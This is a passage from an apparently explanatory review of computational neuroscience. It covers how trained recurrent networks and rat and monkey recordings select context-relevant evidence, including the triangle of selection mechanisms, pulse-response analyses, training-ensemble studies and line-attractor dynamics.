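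for selection vector modulation, direct input modulation and indirect input modulation. The final effect of an irrelevant pulse is $\mathbf w\cdot(\mathbf g_I\odot\mathbf s_I)$, which has to be zero.

All of these are dot products of $\mathbf w$ with known vectors. To build a network that uses only direct input modulation, Pagan and colleagues chose a $\mathbf w$ as close as possible to $\Delta\mathbf g\odot\boldsymbol\rho$ and perpendicular to the three vectors whose dot products with $\mathbf w$ they wanted to be zero. With 100 units, these three conditions leave 97 dimensions to choose from. Averaging the connections of two pure networks with the same recurrent connections gives a mixture of their mechanisms.

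Networks across the whole triangle performed the task and made choices similar to the rats'. Pagan and colleagues analyzed these networks with targeted dimensionality reduction, the method Mante and colleagues had applied to the monkey recordings. The averaged trajectories resembled the monkeys' for every mixture, including pure direct input modulation. The curved trajectories in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex are therefore compatible with any of the three mechanisms. In 2013, Mante and colleagues had rejected changes in the input direction partly because of a simulation that used a large change, but the example with a 19-degree change shows that a small one is enough to perform the task.

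### The response to a single pulse

The time course of the response to a single pulse is more informative. Pagan and colleagues measure the position along the choice axis after a relevant pulse and subtract the position after an irrelevant pulse of the same kind. They call this difference the differential pulse response.

Immediately after the pulse, the recurrent dynamics have had no time to act, so the difference is $\boldsymbol\rho\cdot\Delta\mathbf i$, which is exactly the direct input modulation. Once the state has settled back on the line, the difference is the full $\Delta(\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf i)$. For the numerical cases above, with $L$ again setting the speed at which the state returns to the line, the response is:

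| Time after the pulse | 0 | $1/L$ | $2/L$ | $4/L$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection vector modulation | 0 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Indirect input modulation | 0 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Mixture with 40% direct input modulation | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Direct input modulation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The response measures height in the triangle but can't separate selection vector modulation from indirect input modulation. Pagan and colleagues summarise the response with a slope index, the slope of its best-fitting straight line. In the engineered networks, the slope fell steadily as the share of direct input modulation rose. The slope also depends on how quickly the state relaxes, so it is better suited to ranking solutions than to measuring their exact composition.

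### Recording from seven rats

The rats' task suits this analysis because each 1.3-second trial contains about 52 separate tones. Most rats learned the task in two to five months of automated training.

The experiments used 26 rats. Seven had electrodes, five in the frontal orienting fields and two in the medial prefrontal cortex. The frontal orienting fields help to control turning movements, and researchers compare them with the monkeys' frontal eye field. The team recorded 3,495 units in 199 sessions. When they silenced the frontal orienting fields with light in three rats, the animals' accuracy fell, so the area contributes to the behaviour.

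Responses to successive tones overlap, because a new tone arrives every 25 milliseconds on average. To separate them, Pagan and colleagues assumed that each tone adds the same response kernel to a neuron's firing rate. If tones sound at 100 and 300 milliseconds, the neuron's rate at 500 milliseconds includes the sum of the kernel's values at 400 and 200 milliseconds. They used regression to find the kernels that best fit all the trials, along with separate terms for the choice, the context and the time within the trial. Each neuron has four kernels, one for each type of evidence (location or frequency) in each context. The kernels last 650 milliseconds and have a resolution of 20 milliseconds.

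The researchers then projected the kernels of all of a rat's neurons onto that rat's choice axis, which gave the average movement of neural activity along the axis after a tone. For location and for frequency, they subtracted the response when the feature was irrelevant from the response when it was relevant to get a differential pulse response for each. They had tested the method on the engineered networks, where it recovered the true responses.

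The slopes varied widely among the seven rats. Some responses differed between contexts almost at once, while in others the difference grew gradually. A rat's slope for location did not predict its slope for frequency.

A rat's brain can select the two features differently, even though it has one set of recurrent dynamics for both, because each feature has its own input vector. Suppose a network's selection vector is $(1, 0.5)$ in the location context and $(1, -0.5)$ in the frequency context. If location evidence always arrives as $(0.5, 1)$, the network selects it entirely by selection vector modulation. If frequency evidence arrives as $(1, 0)$ in the frequency context and not at all in the location context, the network selects it entirely by direct input modulation.

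### Predicting behaviour from neurons

If the rat's choice depends on the final position along the choice axis, the differential pulse response should also affect behaviour. Under direct input modulation, context changes the effect of a tone immediately, so even tones that sound just before the rat commits to a choice should show the full effect of context. Under the other two mechanisms, the effect of context takes time to develop, so these last tones should influence the choice almost equally in both contexts, and only earlier tones should show the full effect.

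We can read this from the table above by treating its times as the time left before the choice. If $R(t)$ is the differential pulse response at time $t$ after a pulse and the rat commits at time $T$, then a tone at time $t$ should have a differential effect of $R(T-t)$ on the choice. The behavioural curve is therefore the neural response reversed in time, so a rising neural response predicts a falling behavioural curve, and a flat response predicts a flat curve.

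To measure the behavioural curve, Pagan and colleagues divided the 1.3 seconds into 26 bins of 50 milliseconds. They used a logistic regression to estimate how strongly the tones in each bin affected the choice:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{left})} = \sum_{t=1}^{26}\left(X^L_t w^L_t + X^F_t w^F_t\right) + \beta.$$

Here $X^L_t$ is the log ratio of right to left tones in bin $t$, $X^F_t$ is the same for high and low tones, and $\beta$ allows for a preference for one side. The weights $w$ over the 26 bins form the behavioural kernel. The researchers fitted the regression separately in each context. The differential behavioural kernel for location is the location weights in the location context minus those in the frequency context. For frequency, it is the frequency weights in the frequency context minus those in the location context.

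These kernels also varied in shape among 18 rats that all performed well, so the variety was not limited to the small group with electrodes. As with the neural responses, the shape for location did not predict the shape for frequency.

The seven recorded rats provided 14 pairs of neural and behavioural slopes, two per rat. The neural and behavioural slopes were correlated at −0.73 ($p < 0.01$), in the direction the theory predicts. The correlation was −0.71 for location alone and for frequency alone ($p < 0.1$ for each). To prevent chance features of the same tones from producing a correlation, the researchers calculated the neural slopes from tones in the first half of the stimulus and the behavioural slopes from tones in the second half.

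This is the strongest evidence that the differences between rats are real. If the spread in the neural slopes came only from noisy recordings, those slopes would not predict behaviour. The size of the correlation is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to −0.91 if we treat the 14 pairs as independent.

The correlation supports the view that choices depend on the position along the choice axis, but it doesn't by itself confirm the three mechanisms. If a rat's running total of relevant evidence grew by itself, as in the two-unit circuit with strong inhibition, the differential pulse response would rise and early tones would count for more than late ones. A set of rats whose totals grew at different rates could therefore produce a similar correlation even if they all selected evidence in the same way.

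### How far the sample reaches

One rat supplied 2,047 of the 3,495 units, and the other six supplied between 54 and 832 each. The two rats with electrodes in the medial prefrontal cortex supplied 112 and 98. Pagan and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two areas and analysed them together, but with only 210 units from two animals in the medial prefrontal cortex, a moderate difference would be hard to detect. The rats were all male. Seven rats are enough to show that individuals differ but not which solutions are common.

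Other work suggests that equally accurate animals can differ. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* studies two monkeys that switched between a "stay" rule and a "shift" rule. They had almost the same overall accuracy ($p = 0.93$ for a difference), but their neural activity was organised differently and their reaction times differed strongly ($p = 10^{-15}$). Because the task was different, this result is evidence for individual differences in general and not for the triangle.

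Chang (2025), in *Learning flexible decision-making in rats and recurrent neural networks*, studied how such differences develop. Almost all the networks first learned to accumulate evidence along a line attractor and then learned to use the context, and the rats learned in a similar order. Individuals may therefore accumulate evidence in the same way and differ mainly in what they learn afterwards. The rats were trained in stages, which could explain the order in which they learned, but the networks were trained on the full task from the start.

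### When the choice axis rotates

The triangle is based on the assumption that the choice axis points the same way in both contexts. In the rats, the two axes were 1.6 degrees apart on average, and in six of the seven rats the angle was no larger than expected by chance. The 2013 recordings also had a common axis. However, Pagan and colleagues discuss a 2021 study in which Gouki Okazawa and colleagues found that the choice axis in monkeys' parietal cortex rotated between two tasks.

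They extend the theory to cover this case. Because $\mathbf s\cdot\boldsymbol\rho = 1$ and $\boldsymbol\rho$ has length 1, the part of the selection vector parallel to the choice axis is the axis itself, so $\mathbf s = \boldsymbol\rho + \mathbf s_\perp$. The change in the selection vector therefore has two parts:

$$\Delta\mathbf s\cdot\bar{\mathbf i} = \Delta\mathbf s_\perp\cdot\bar{\mathbf i} + \Delta\boldsymbol\rho\cdot\bar{\mathbf i}.$$

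The term with $\Delta\boldsymbol\rho$ is line attractor modulation. There are now four parts, including the two kinds of input modulation, so a solution is a point in a tetrahedron. "Parallel" and "perpendicular" input modulation are now defined relative to the average of the two choice axes.

In one pure case of line attractor modulation, the input is always $(0,1)$, while the choice axis and the selection vector are both $(0,1)$ when the input is relevant and $(1,0)$ when it is irrelevant. A relevant pulse therefore moves the state by 1 and an irrelevant one by 0. Mante and colleagues considered this kind of rotating choice axis and rejected it for their monkeys.

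If the axes rotate between contexts, the pulse test is weaker because a fast response no longer implies direct input modulation. In this example, the input is the same in both contexts, yet the difference between them appears immediately because the pulse lies along one context's axis and at right angles to the other's.

A rotation of 1.6 degrees is probably too small to matter much. It changes the axis by about 0.028, so for an input vector of length 1 it could account for at most 3% of the required difference of 1. For an input vector of length 6, most of which has no effect on the decision, it could account for up to 17%.

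### Straight lines and linear dynamics

The choice axis also has to be straight. While the tones played, a straight line accounted for 73.3% of the variance in the rats' choice-related activity, and the activity curved into a second dimension only later. Okazawa and colleagues found that the axis in the parietal cortex was curved because activity there also varied with trial difficulty. *The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning* (2026) describes curved paths in the prefrontal cortex too. In that study the context changed the rewards, which shifted the paths mainly along the decision axis, and a single readout, fixed across contexts, could explain the resulting biases. However, the contexts changed which choice the subject favoured rather than which evidence counted.

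The theory also treats the dynamics as linear, so a tone should have the same effect whenever it sounds and whatever came before it. Pagan and colleagues found in their data that the differential pulse response did not depend noticeably on the time within the trial or on earlier evidence. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found that linear models with external inputs accurately reproduced the activity of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex within each context.

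*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* is harder to reconcile with this assumption. Simultaneous recordings of hundreds of neurons in the frontal cortex and striatum of rats showed two phases of activity while the animals accumulated pulses of sound. The activity was first driven mainly by the sensory input, then changed direction and evolved mostly under its own dynamics. The time of this change varied widely from trial to trial, and evidence that arrived after it had no effect on the choice.

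Early commitment of this kind could produce behavioural kernels that look like those of a slow mechanism. If a rat commits at a random moment between 0.65 and 1.3 seconds, a tone at 1.0 second can affect the choice on only 46% of trials, and a tone at 1.2 seconds on only 15%. The differential behavioural kernel would fall towards the end of the stimulus even if the rat used pure direct input modulation. Differences in when the rats commit could therefore explain some of the differences in their behavioural slopes.

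Finally, the triangle includes only solutions with a line attractor. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks that learned a context-dependent integration task under a penalty for resembling the usual solution. Ordinary networks moved along a line of approximate fixed points in a separate region of state space for each context. The penalised networks oscillated instead, and their trajectories differed between contexts more in shape than in location. These networks have no position in the triangle because they have no fixed choice axis or selection vector to decompose.

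## Whether training leads networks to one solution

Pagan and colleagues could build a working network at any point in the triangle of mechanisms, but the networks they trained ended up near one corner. If training reliably produces one solution, that solution is a natural guess about how the brain does the task. The strength of this guess depends on why training produces that solution, so it matters whether other training methods produce it too.

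### Two large ensembles

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on a version of the rats' task. Each had 100 hyperbolic tangent units and its own random starting connections. Each network trained on 120,000 batches of 256 trials, about 31 million trials in all. In each context, the team found a row of fixed points, linearised the network at the one whose output was closest to zero, and calculated each of the three mechanisms' share there. The results were similar at other fixed points.

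Most of the networks lay near the corner for pure selection vector modulation. However, they all had the same size, response curve, training method and scale of starting connections, and differed only in their random starting values and random trials. The result shows that these random differences matter little under one training setup, but not how much the setup matters.

Langdon and Engel set up their 200 networks differently, using the design of their 50-unit network described earlier, with rectified linear units and a penalty on high firing rates. They fitted latent circuits (small networks with one node per task variable) to each network and again kept the ten best. Circuits fitted to the same network had very similar connections, with an average correlation of 0.98 between the best circuit and the others. The connections varied 4.3 times as much across networks as across fits to a single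 network.

The circuits fell into three clusters when plotted along their two main directions of variation, which capture 42% of the variance. The largest cluster contains symmetric circuits that treat left and right evidence alike. In the two smaller clusters, context inhibits some sensory nodes more strongly than others, and the more inhibited nodes compensate by exciting themselves more strongly. One of the smaller clusters represents left evidence more strongly, and the other represents right evidence more strongly.

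To check that the clusters differ, Langdon and Engel took a circuit from one network, froze its connections, and refitted only the matrix that maps its nodes onto the units of another network. The fit was significantly worse when the two networks came from different clusters. In all three clusters, though, context nodes inhibit the irrelevant sensory nodes.

Whether this counts as one solution or three depends on how finely we describe it. Stronger self-excitation of the sensory nodes raises the share of selection vector modulation, as in the earlier example. If the cue silences the irrelevant nodes completely, the share is 10% for self-excitation of 0.2 and 40% for 0.8. Two networks can therefore use the same inhibitory mechanism but lie at different points in the triangle.

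Pagan and colleagues place the idealised latent circuit at the corner for pure indirect input modulation, so the two training recipes may lead to different corners. Langdon and Engel could have settled this by calculating the shares for their 200 networks, but they did not.

### One network in two sets of coordinates

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice between activations and firing rates. The technical note in which Pagan and colleagues relate the two descriptions contains the derivation. Let $J$ hold the recurrent connections, let $D$ again be the diagonal matrix of the units' slopes at a fixed point, and let $\mathbf u$ be the input that a pulse delivers to each unit. Near the fixed point, the activations $\mathbf x$ and the firing rates $\mathbf r$ follow

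$$\tau\dot{\mathbf x} = (-1 + JD)\,\mathbf x + \mathbf u, \qquad \tau\dot{\mathbf r} = (-1 + DJ)\,\mathbf r + D\mathbf u,$$

where 1 stands for the identity matrix. Multiplying the first equation by $D$ and writing $\mathbf r$ for $D\mathbf x$ gives the second, so both describe the same trajectories.

The input vector is $\mathbf u$ in the first equation and $D\mathbf u$ in the second. If the input connections are fixed, the cue can change only $D\mathbf u$, through the slopes in $D$.

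The selection vectors differ as well. The selection vector for firing rates, $\mathbf s_r$, satisfies $\mathbf s_r^T DJ = \mathbf s_r^T$, since the recurrent input has to cancel the decay exactly. Multiplying from the right by $D$ gives

$$(\mathbf s_r^T D)\,JD = \mathbf s_r^T D,$$

which gives the relation $\mathbf s_x = D\mathbf s_r$ from the previous section. The final movement along the line is then the same in both descriptions:

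$$\mathbf s_x\cdot\mathbf u = \mathbf s_r^T D\,\mathbf u = \mathbf s_r\cdot\mathbf i_r, \qquad \text{where } \mathbf i_r = D\mathbf u.$$

This requires the scale along the line to carry over from one description to the other too. If an analyst separately rescales the line's direction to length one in each description, the two numbers differ by a constant factor in each context.

The difference between contexts, however, splits up differently. Since $\mathbf u$ is the same in both contexts,

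$$\Delta\mathbf s_x\cdot\mathbf u = \Delta\mathbf s_r\cdot\bar{\mathbf i}_r + \bar{\mathbf s}_r\cdot\Delta\mathbf i_r,$$

in the notation of the previous section. The left side consists entirely of selection vector modulation. The right side divides the same number into selection vector modulation and input modulation. The activation-based selection vector contains both effects, because the slopes are part of it.

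In an example network of three units, evidence arrives at an entry unit, which excites a relay unit, which excites a unit that holds the running total. All connections have strength 1, including the holding unit's connection to itself, which keeps the total from decaying. When the evidence is relevant, all slopes are 1. With the units in the order total, entry, relay, the selection vector is $(1,1,1)$ and the input vector is $(0,1,0)$ in both descriptions, so a pulse moves the total by 1.

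Two networks can use their cues to block irrelevant evidence at different places. In one network, the cue sets the slope of the entry unit to 0, and in the other, the slope of the relay unit.

| Cue switches off | Firing rates: selection vector | Firing rates: input vector | Activations: selection vector | Activations: input vector | Final movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry unit | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
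| Relay unit | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

In terms of firing rates, the network that switches off its entry unit uses pure input modulation, and the network that switches off its relay uses pure selection vector modulation. In terms of activations, both use pure selection vector modulation, so only the firing-rate description shows where along the path the cue acts.

This matters for the claim that trained networks select evidence through their recurrent dynamics. If the claim means only that selection happens inside the network, it must be true of every network that receives both signals at full strength through fixed connections. If it means that the recurrent dynamics change while a pulse's initial effect on firing rates stays the same, it could be false. The 2013 analysis could not test this second version, but Pagan and colleagues tested it in 1,000 networks,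 and it held for most of them. The rank-one networks described earlier are counterexamples, because they solve the task with a selection vector whose direction, in terms of firing rates, does not change.

Firing rates are probably better for comparing networks with animals, because electrodes record spikes. The entry unit in the example shows that input modulation in this sense can still happen inside the integrating network.

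### The response curve of the units

Tolmachev and Engel tested whether the solution depends on the units' activation function, the curve that relates input to firing rate. They compared rectified linear, S-shaped and hyperbolic tangent units, each with and without the rule that a unit must be either excitatory or inhibitory. For each of the six designs, they trained 100 networks of 100 units and analysed the 50 that performed best. The other 50 gave similar results.

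To compare two networks, the researchers reduced each network's activity to its ten main directions, rotated one set of trajectories to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the remaining difference. Networks with hyperbolic tangent units clustered together, far from the other two kinds. Separating excitatory from inhibitory units made no difference to hyperbolic tangent networks and a modest difference to the others.

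Before training, the trajectories of networks with random connections already differed by response curve, and training amplified the difference. The arrangement of the fixed points is more informative, because it was nearly the same in random networks of all six designs and differed only after training. The team calculated the fixed points for 50 combinations of context, relevant coherence and irrelevant coherence. In rectified linear and S-shaped networks, the stable points clustered at the two choices, and the irrelevant signal moved them only a little. In hyperbolic tangent networks, they spread almost evenly over a sheet in each context, so the irrelevant signal remained clearly visible in the final state.

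This complicates the comparison between Mante and colleagues' 2013 network and the monkeys. The network used hyperbolic tangent units, and strong irrelevant signals were one of the features it shared with the recordings. With a different response curve, training might have produced weaker irrelevant signals, so the match depends partly on a choice made before training.

The saturated circuit that Tolmachev and Engel found in hyperbolic tangent networks is also awkward for a linear analysis. In the earlier example, the relevant node rests at an activation of −2 and the irrelevant node at +2, where both have the same slope of 0.07, so linearising at rest would reveal no selection at all. The nodes respond differently only to inputs that are large enough to move them along the curve:

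| Added input | Change in relevant node | Change in irrelevant node | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 6.5 |

A network of this kind would look different if linearised with the stimulus on instead of off. The networks of Tolmachev and Engel received a constant background input on each sensory channel whenever a stimulus was present, whereas the triangle analysis uses the fixed points between pulses. Their task also required little integration, since the networks had to answer from 100 milliseconds after the stimulus began. So the 1,000 networks of Pagan and colleagues may not have learned the saturated circuit, even though they used the same kind of unit.

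The response curve also had an effect in other tasks. Hyperbolic tangent networks differed from the others in a task that required a response only to strong inputs, and in one that required the network to remember a number. Tolmachev and Engel doubt that such networks are the best model of a brain.

### Starting connections, size and reward

The starting connections seem to matter less for this task, at least with standard training. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, William Qian and Cengiz Pehlevan trained 128-unit networks with starting connections at four scales from 0.01 to 1.5, using ten random seeds for each. Above a scale of about 1, a random network of this type tends to produce chaotic activity. All the networks nevertheless learned the usual solution, with one line of slow points for each context. A linear map could predict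 any network's activity from any other's almost perfectly. Comparing the networks' dynamics instead grouped them somewhat by starting scale, but the differences were small.

There is less evidence on the effect of network size. Langdon and Engel repeated their analysis with networks of 150 units instead of 50 and got the same results. The penalty on large connections matters more, since it shifted the balance between input modulation and selection vector modulation in Zhang and colleagues' networks.

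Animals learn from rewards, which raises the question of whether networks that learn from rewards reach a different solution. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained rectified linear networks on the context-dependent task using both supervised and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the loss compares the network's output with the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out choices, and training makes a choice more likely if it earned more reward than expected. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method that limits how much the network's behaviour can change in each update.

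When the stimulus stayed on for a long time, the activity of networks trained with supervised learning almost always settled at a fixed point. Networks trained with reinforcement learning often settled into a quasi-periodic oscillation, which never repeats exactly. These oscillations were more common when the coherences were low. Drawing the initial connection weights from a wider distribution also made them much more common after reinforcement learning, but had almost no effect after supervised learning. Reinforcement learning produced groups of similar size for positive and negative relevant evidence, whereas supervised learning produced groups of unequal size.

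The training method clearly affected the solution in this experiment, but the result is limited evidence about selection. The oscillations are where activity ends up if the stimulus continues, and a real trial may finish before then. They also concern how the network encodes the evidence during the stimulus. Networks of both kinds used fixed points for at least some stimuli, and the comparison does not show whether either kind relies more on changes in the selection vector or in the input vector.

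Reinforcement learning also only partly resembles how animals learn. Proximal policy optimisation still uses gradients to adjust every connection in the network, and a brain has no known way of doing exactly that. If replacing the loss alone can change the final dynamics, replacing the learning rule could change them further.

### Penalising the usual solution

Qian and Pehlevan's networks all found the same solution, and they argue that this is a problem if the purpose of training networks is to generate hypotheses. They attribute it to a simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find solutions with few, low-dimensional structures such as fixed points. Their method trains one network normally and then trains another with the loss

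$$\mathcal L' = \mathcal L + \lambda\,S,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the error on the task, $\lambda$ is 0.05, and $S$ measures how well a linear map can predict the first network's activity from the second's. Activity that affects the output doesn't count towards $S$, because any two networks that solve the task must have similar outputs. A third network can then avoid resembling either of the first two.

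Penalising accurate prediction of the old network's activity from the new one's detects copying that the reverse prediction would miss. For example, the new network could copy the old solution in some of its units and fill the rest with large, irrelevant fluctuations. Its activity would still predict the old network's perfectly, but the old network's activity would fail to predict the new one's because it contains none of the fluctuations.

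For the context-dependent task, the method produced the oscillating networks described at the end of the previous section. A linear decoder could read the context from the activity of ordinary networks, but for the first alternative network, the decoder needed a nonlinear transformation of the activity to do this well. Ordinary networks usually performed better under the conditions used in training, but the second alternative network did moderately better when the input was very noisy.

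There were only two alternative networks for this task, and both probably resemble a brain less than ordinary networks do. In ordinary networks, as in the recordings from monkeys and rats, a linear decoder can read both signals throughout the trial. In the first alternative network, estimates of the irrelevant signal were often inconsistent with the actual stimulus. Qian and Pehlevan reply that researchers also need unrealistic solutions to find out when and why the simple ones resemble biology.

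### How many solutions a task has

When several networks reach the same performance by different means, researchers call the solutions degenerate. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this in a network so small that they could map nearly all of its solutions. It has two units, four connections and no input:

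$$\dot{\mathbf x} = -\mathbf x + W\tanh(\mathbf x), \qquad \mathbf x(0) = (1, 0).$$

The only requirement is that the state be at the target, $(0,1)$, at time 10. Training 10,000 such networks from random connections produced at least three kinds of solution. Some networks have a stable fixed point near the target, so the state arrives and stays there. Others have a cycle that repeatedly passes near the target. In the rest, the state grows, passes through the target at time 10 and then decays to zero.

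All three have a low loss, because the loss depends only on the state at time 10. Some solutions form a continuous family, so a network could change gradually from one to another without losing accuracy. Others fall into separate groups with no such path between them, and the starting connections determine which group a network reaches. The loss for the 2013 network also depended only on the end of the trial, so in principle it could allow similarly varied solutions.

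Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three larger tasks: comparing the size of two pulses, comparing two time intervals, and reproducing an interval. They classified the networks by reducing each one to a graph. Each node is a region of state space in which the output is the same and the same inputs lead to the same future, and each arrow is a move between regions. The 400 networks for each task produced only a handful of distinct graphs, and four graphs accounted for most of the networks in the interval reproduction task.

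The types often differed most clearly outside the conditions used in training. In the interval task, two signals mark the start and end of an interval, and the network must then wait equally long before responding. Some networks used the same path through state space to time both the interval and the wait. If the second signal came too late, these networks responded before it arrived. A classifier could partly predict a network's type from its activity on ordinary trials.

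Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained thousands of networks with varied designs on a few standard tasks and found that the arrangement of fixed points was largely the same across designs, though trajectory shapes differed. Turner and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of tasks and to their own use of unexpected inputs. The context-dependent task seems to fall in between. Tolmachev and Engel note that it was an exception in the earlier study, because the connections between fixed points were different in rectified linear and hyperbolic tangent networks. In a 2025 paper, Ann Huang and colleagues set out to measure and control this kind of variation between networks across tasks.

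The number of solutions also depends on how we compare the networks. Forty networks that predict one another's activity almost perfectly appear to share one solution. They might still respond differently to a much stronger irrelevant signal, the kind of test that distinguished saturation from inhibition.

### From trained networks to brains

The usual argument for using trained networks to study the brain is that their designers don't specify how to solve the task. If nearly all the networks develop the same mechanism, and their activity resembles the animals' neural activity, then the animals probably use that mechanism too.

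The weakness is in the resemblance. Let $S$ be the mechanism that training finds and $O$ another that also works. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(S\mid\text{data})}{P(O\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data}\mid S)}{P(\text{data}\mid O)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(O)}.$$

Engineered networks from all over the triangle produced averaged trajectories like those of the monkeys, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1 for this kind of data. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the second ratio, the relative probability of the two mechanisms before considering the data. Suppose 95% of trained networks use $S$. Then $S$ is 95% likely in a monkey only if monkeys learn the two mechanisms in the same proportions as the networks do. If monkeys were equally likely to learn either, the same recordings would leave the two mechanisms about equally likely.

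There is little reason to expect the frequencies to match, since they change with the response curve, the penalty on connections and the form of the loss. Researchers chose these settings mostly for convenience or because they worked. Pagan and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their results. Training had produced only networks in one corner, so they needed the mathematics of the solutions to find the others.

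Training also can't find a solution that the set-up excludes, so these networks' failure to learn early selection isn't evidence against animals using it.

A result from trained networks is stronger evidence about the brain when it holds across many training setups. Trained networks differ in how they keep the irrelevant signal from reaching the decision, but standard supervised training has almost always produced a slow direction along which the network accumulates evidence. Accumulation along such a direction is therefore a better candidate for a mechanism shared with the brain than any particular way of selecting the evidence.

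In some rats, the difference between contexts built up gradually after a tone, as selection vector modulation predicts, but in others it appeared almost at once. Recurrent dynamics faster than the analysis's 20-millisecond resolution could also make the difference look immediate. Pagan and colleagues think this is unlikely for most of the rats, because the speed of selection varied smoothly from one rat to the next. If they are right, trained networks find only part of the range of solutions seen in seven rats.

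## Whether evidence is accumulated along a line attractor

Most accounts of the task assume a line attractor. Networks trained in the usual way nearly always develop an approximate one, partly because their training trials are noisy. When Mante and colleagues trained a network on strong signals without internal noise, it instead developed a saddle point with two end states, and slow points occurred only close to the saddle.

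### What noise in training does

Near a saddle, any distance from the starting point grows by itself, so early evidence counts for more than late evidence. Suppose the distance grows by a ninth at every step. The weights of the 75 draws are then the mirror image of those for the isolated unit in the first section, which lost a tenth of its activity per step, so the accuracy is the same. With a noise of 1, the two kinds of network compare as follows:

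| Coherence | Perfect line attractor | Saddle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 81% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 99% |

When signals are weak, lasting integration improves accuracy by about 14 percentage points, so training on them strongly favours connections that preserve the accumulated total. The gain is less than two points at a coherence of 0.5, and there is none without noise. A saddle is also easier to build than a line attractor, because it only needs a positive eigenvalue, while a line attractor needs one very close to zero.

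The noise-free network still selected evidence through its selection vector, so findings against a line attractor in the brain would not rule out this kind of selection.

The two arrangements also differ in where the activity ends up, because only a line attractor leaves the state further along when the evidence is stronger. This difference is hard to check in the monkeys' neural activity, because it also drifted towards choice 1. When Mante and colleagues simulated simple accumulators, an urgency signal reproduced this asymmetry between the choices whether or not the accumulator was unstable, so we can't tell from the asymmetry which arrangement the monkeys had.

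### Many slow modes in the monkeys' activity

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues looked for a line attractor in the monkey recordings by fitting linear systems to the average responses during the 750 milliseconds of dots. Each system has a hidden state $\mathbf x$ that changes in steps of 50 milliseconds:

$$\mathbf x_{t+1} = A\,\mathbf x_t + B_m\mathbf u_m(t) + B_c\mathbf u_c(t).$$

The matrix $A$ describes the recurrent dynamics, and $B_m$ and $B_c$ determine the directions in which motion and colour push the state. Another matrix converts the hidden state into the responses of the recorded units. The fit also estimates the inputs $\mathbf u_m$ and $\mathbf u_c$. The context changes $A$ in one class of models and the $B$ matrices in another, and the two classes fitted equally well.

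Each eigenvector of $A$, together with its eigenvalue, is a mode, a pattern of activity that fades or persists independently of the others. A mode whose eigenvalue has size 0.9 keeps 90% of its activity at each step. Over the 15 steps of the stimulus, the differences between modes become large:

| Size of eigenvalue | Time constant | Activity left after 750 ms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 140 ms | 0.5% |
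| 0.8 | 224 ms | 3.5% |
| 0.9 | 475 ms | 21% |
| 0.98 | 2.5 s | 74% |

The largest eigenvalue averaged between 0.96 and 0.99, depending on the model class and context. A mode with an eigenvalue in this range keeps 54% to 86% of its activity until the dots disappear, as expected of an approximate line attractor.

Surprisingly many other modes were slow. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues counted a mode as slow if its eigenvalue was larger than 0.8. In the models with fixed recurrent dynamics, 55% of the modes were slow. In the models whose dynamics changed, 35% were slow in the motion context and 41% in the colour context. The same analysis of a trained network gave only 20% to 22%. The network had more than one slow mode because its line attractor was slightly curved, and a single linear mode can't follow a curve.

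The threshold for a slow mode is generous, however. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.8 loses over 96% of a pulse by the end of the stimulus, so it could help to process evidence for a few hundred milliseconds but couldn't hold the final total. Some of the slow modes also had little to do with evidence and accounted for activity that was the same on every kind of trial and seemed to follow time. The result therefore counts against a circuit with one slow direction in which everything else fades immediately, but it is compatible with a single direction that stores the total until the end.

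The linear models needed between 13 and 18 hidden variables, although four are enough to describe the task. Nonlinear dynamics don't seem to explain the extra variables. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues compared the linear models with a more flexible one, in which an input could affect activity at any moment in any way, and the flexible model predicted left-out conditions hardly any better.

### Two phases of integration

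To see which modes carried the choice, the researchers subtracted the average activity over all conditions and found, at each moment, the direction in which the remaining activity varied most. Early in the stimulus, this direction matched modes with eigenvalues of 0.7 to 0.8 that rotated at more than one turn per second. Late in the stimulus, it matched modes with eigenvalues above 0.9 that barely rotated.

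A single linear system can produce these two phases without any change in its dynamics. Suppose evidence arrives for 250 milliseconds and then stops. Each step of evidence adds 3 to a fast mode, which keeps 75% of its activity from one step to the next, and 1 to a slow mode, which keeps 98%.

| Time | Fast mode | Slow mode | Angle from the fast mode's direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 ms | 9.2 | 4.8 | 28° |
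| 500 ms | 2.2 | 4.3 | 63° |
| 750 ms | 0.5 | 3.9 | 83° |

The fast mode dominates at first because the evidence enters it more strongly, and the slow mode dominates later because its activity decays more slowly. In the monkeys, the relevant input also entered most strongly through modes with intermediate eigenvalues.

The team found both components when they projected the recorded activity onto the early and late directions. Along the early direction, a choice signal appeared and then faded. Unlike the motion and colour signals, it depended only on the relevant evidence. Along the late direction, which lay only 18 degrees from the 2013 choice axis, the choice signal built up steadily in both contexts. The trained network did not show two phases under the same analysis, so fitting a linear model to a nonlinear system doesn't automatically create them. In monkey F, though, the separation between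 the phases was weaker or absent.

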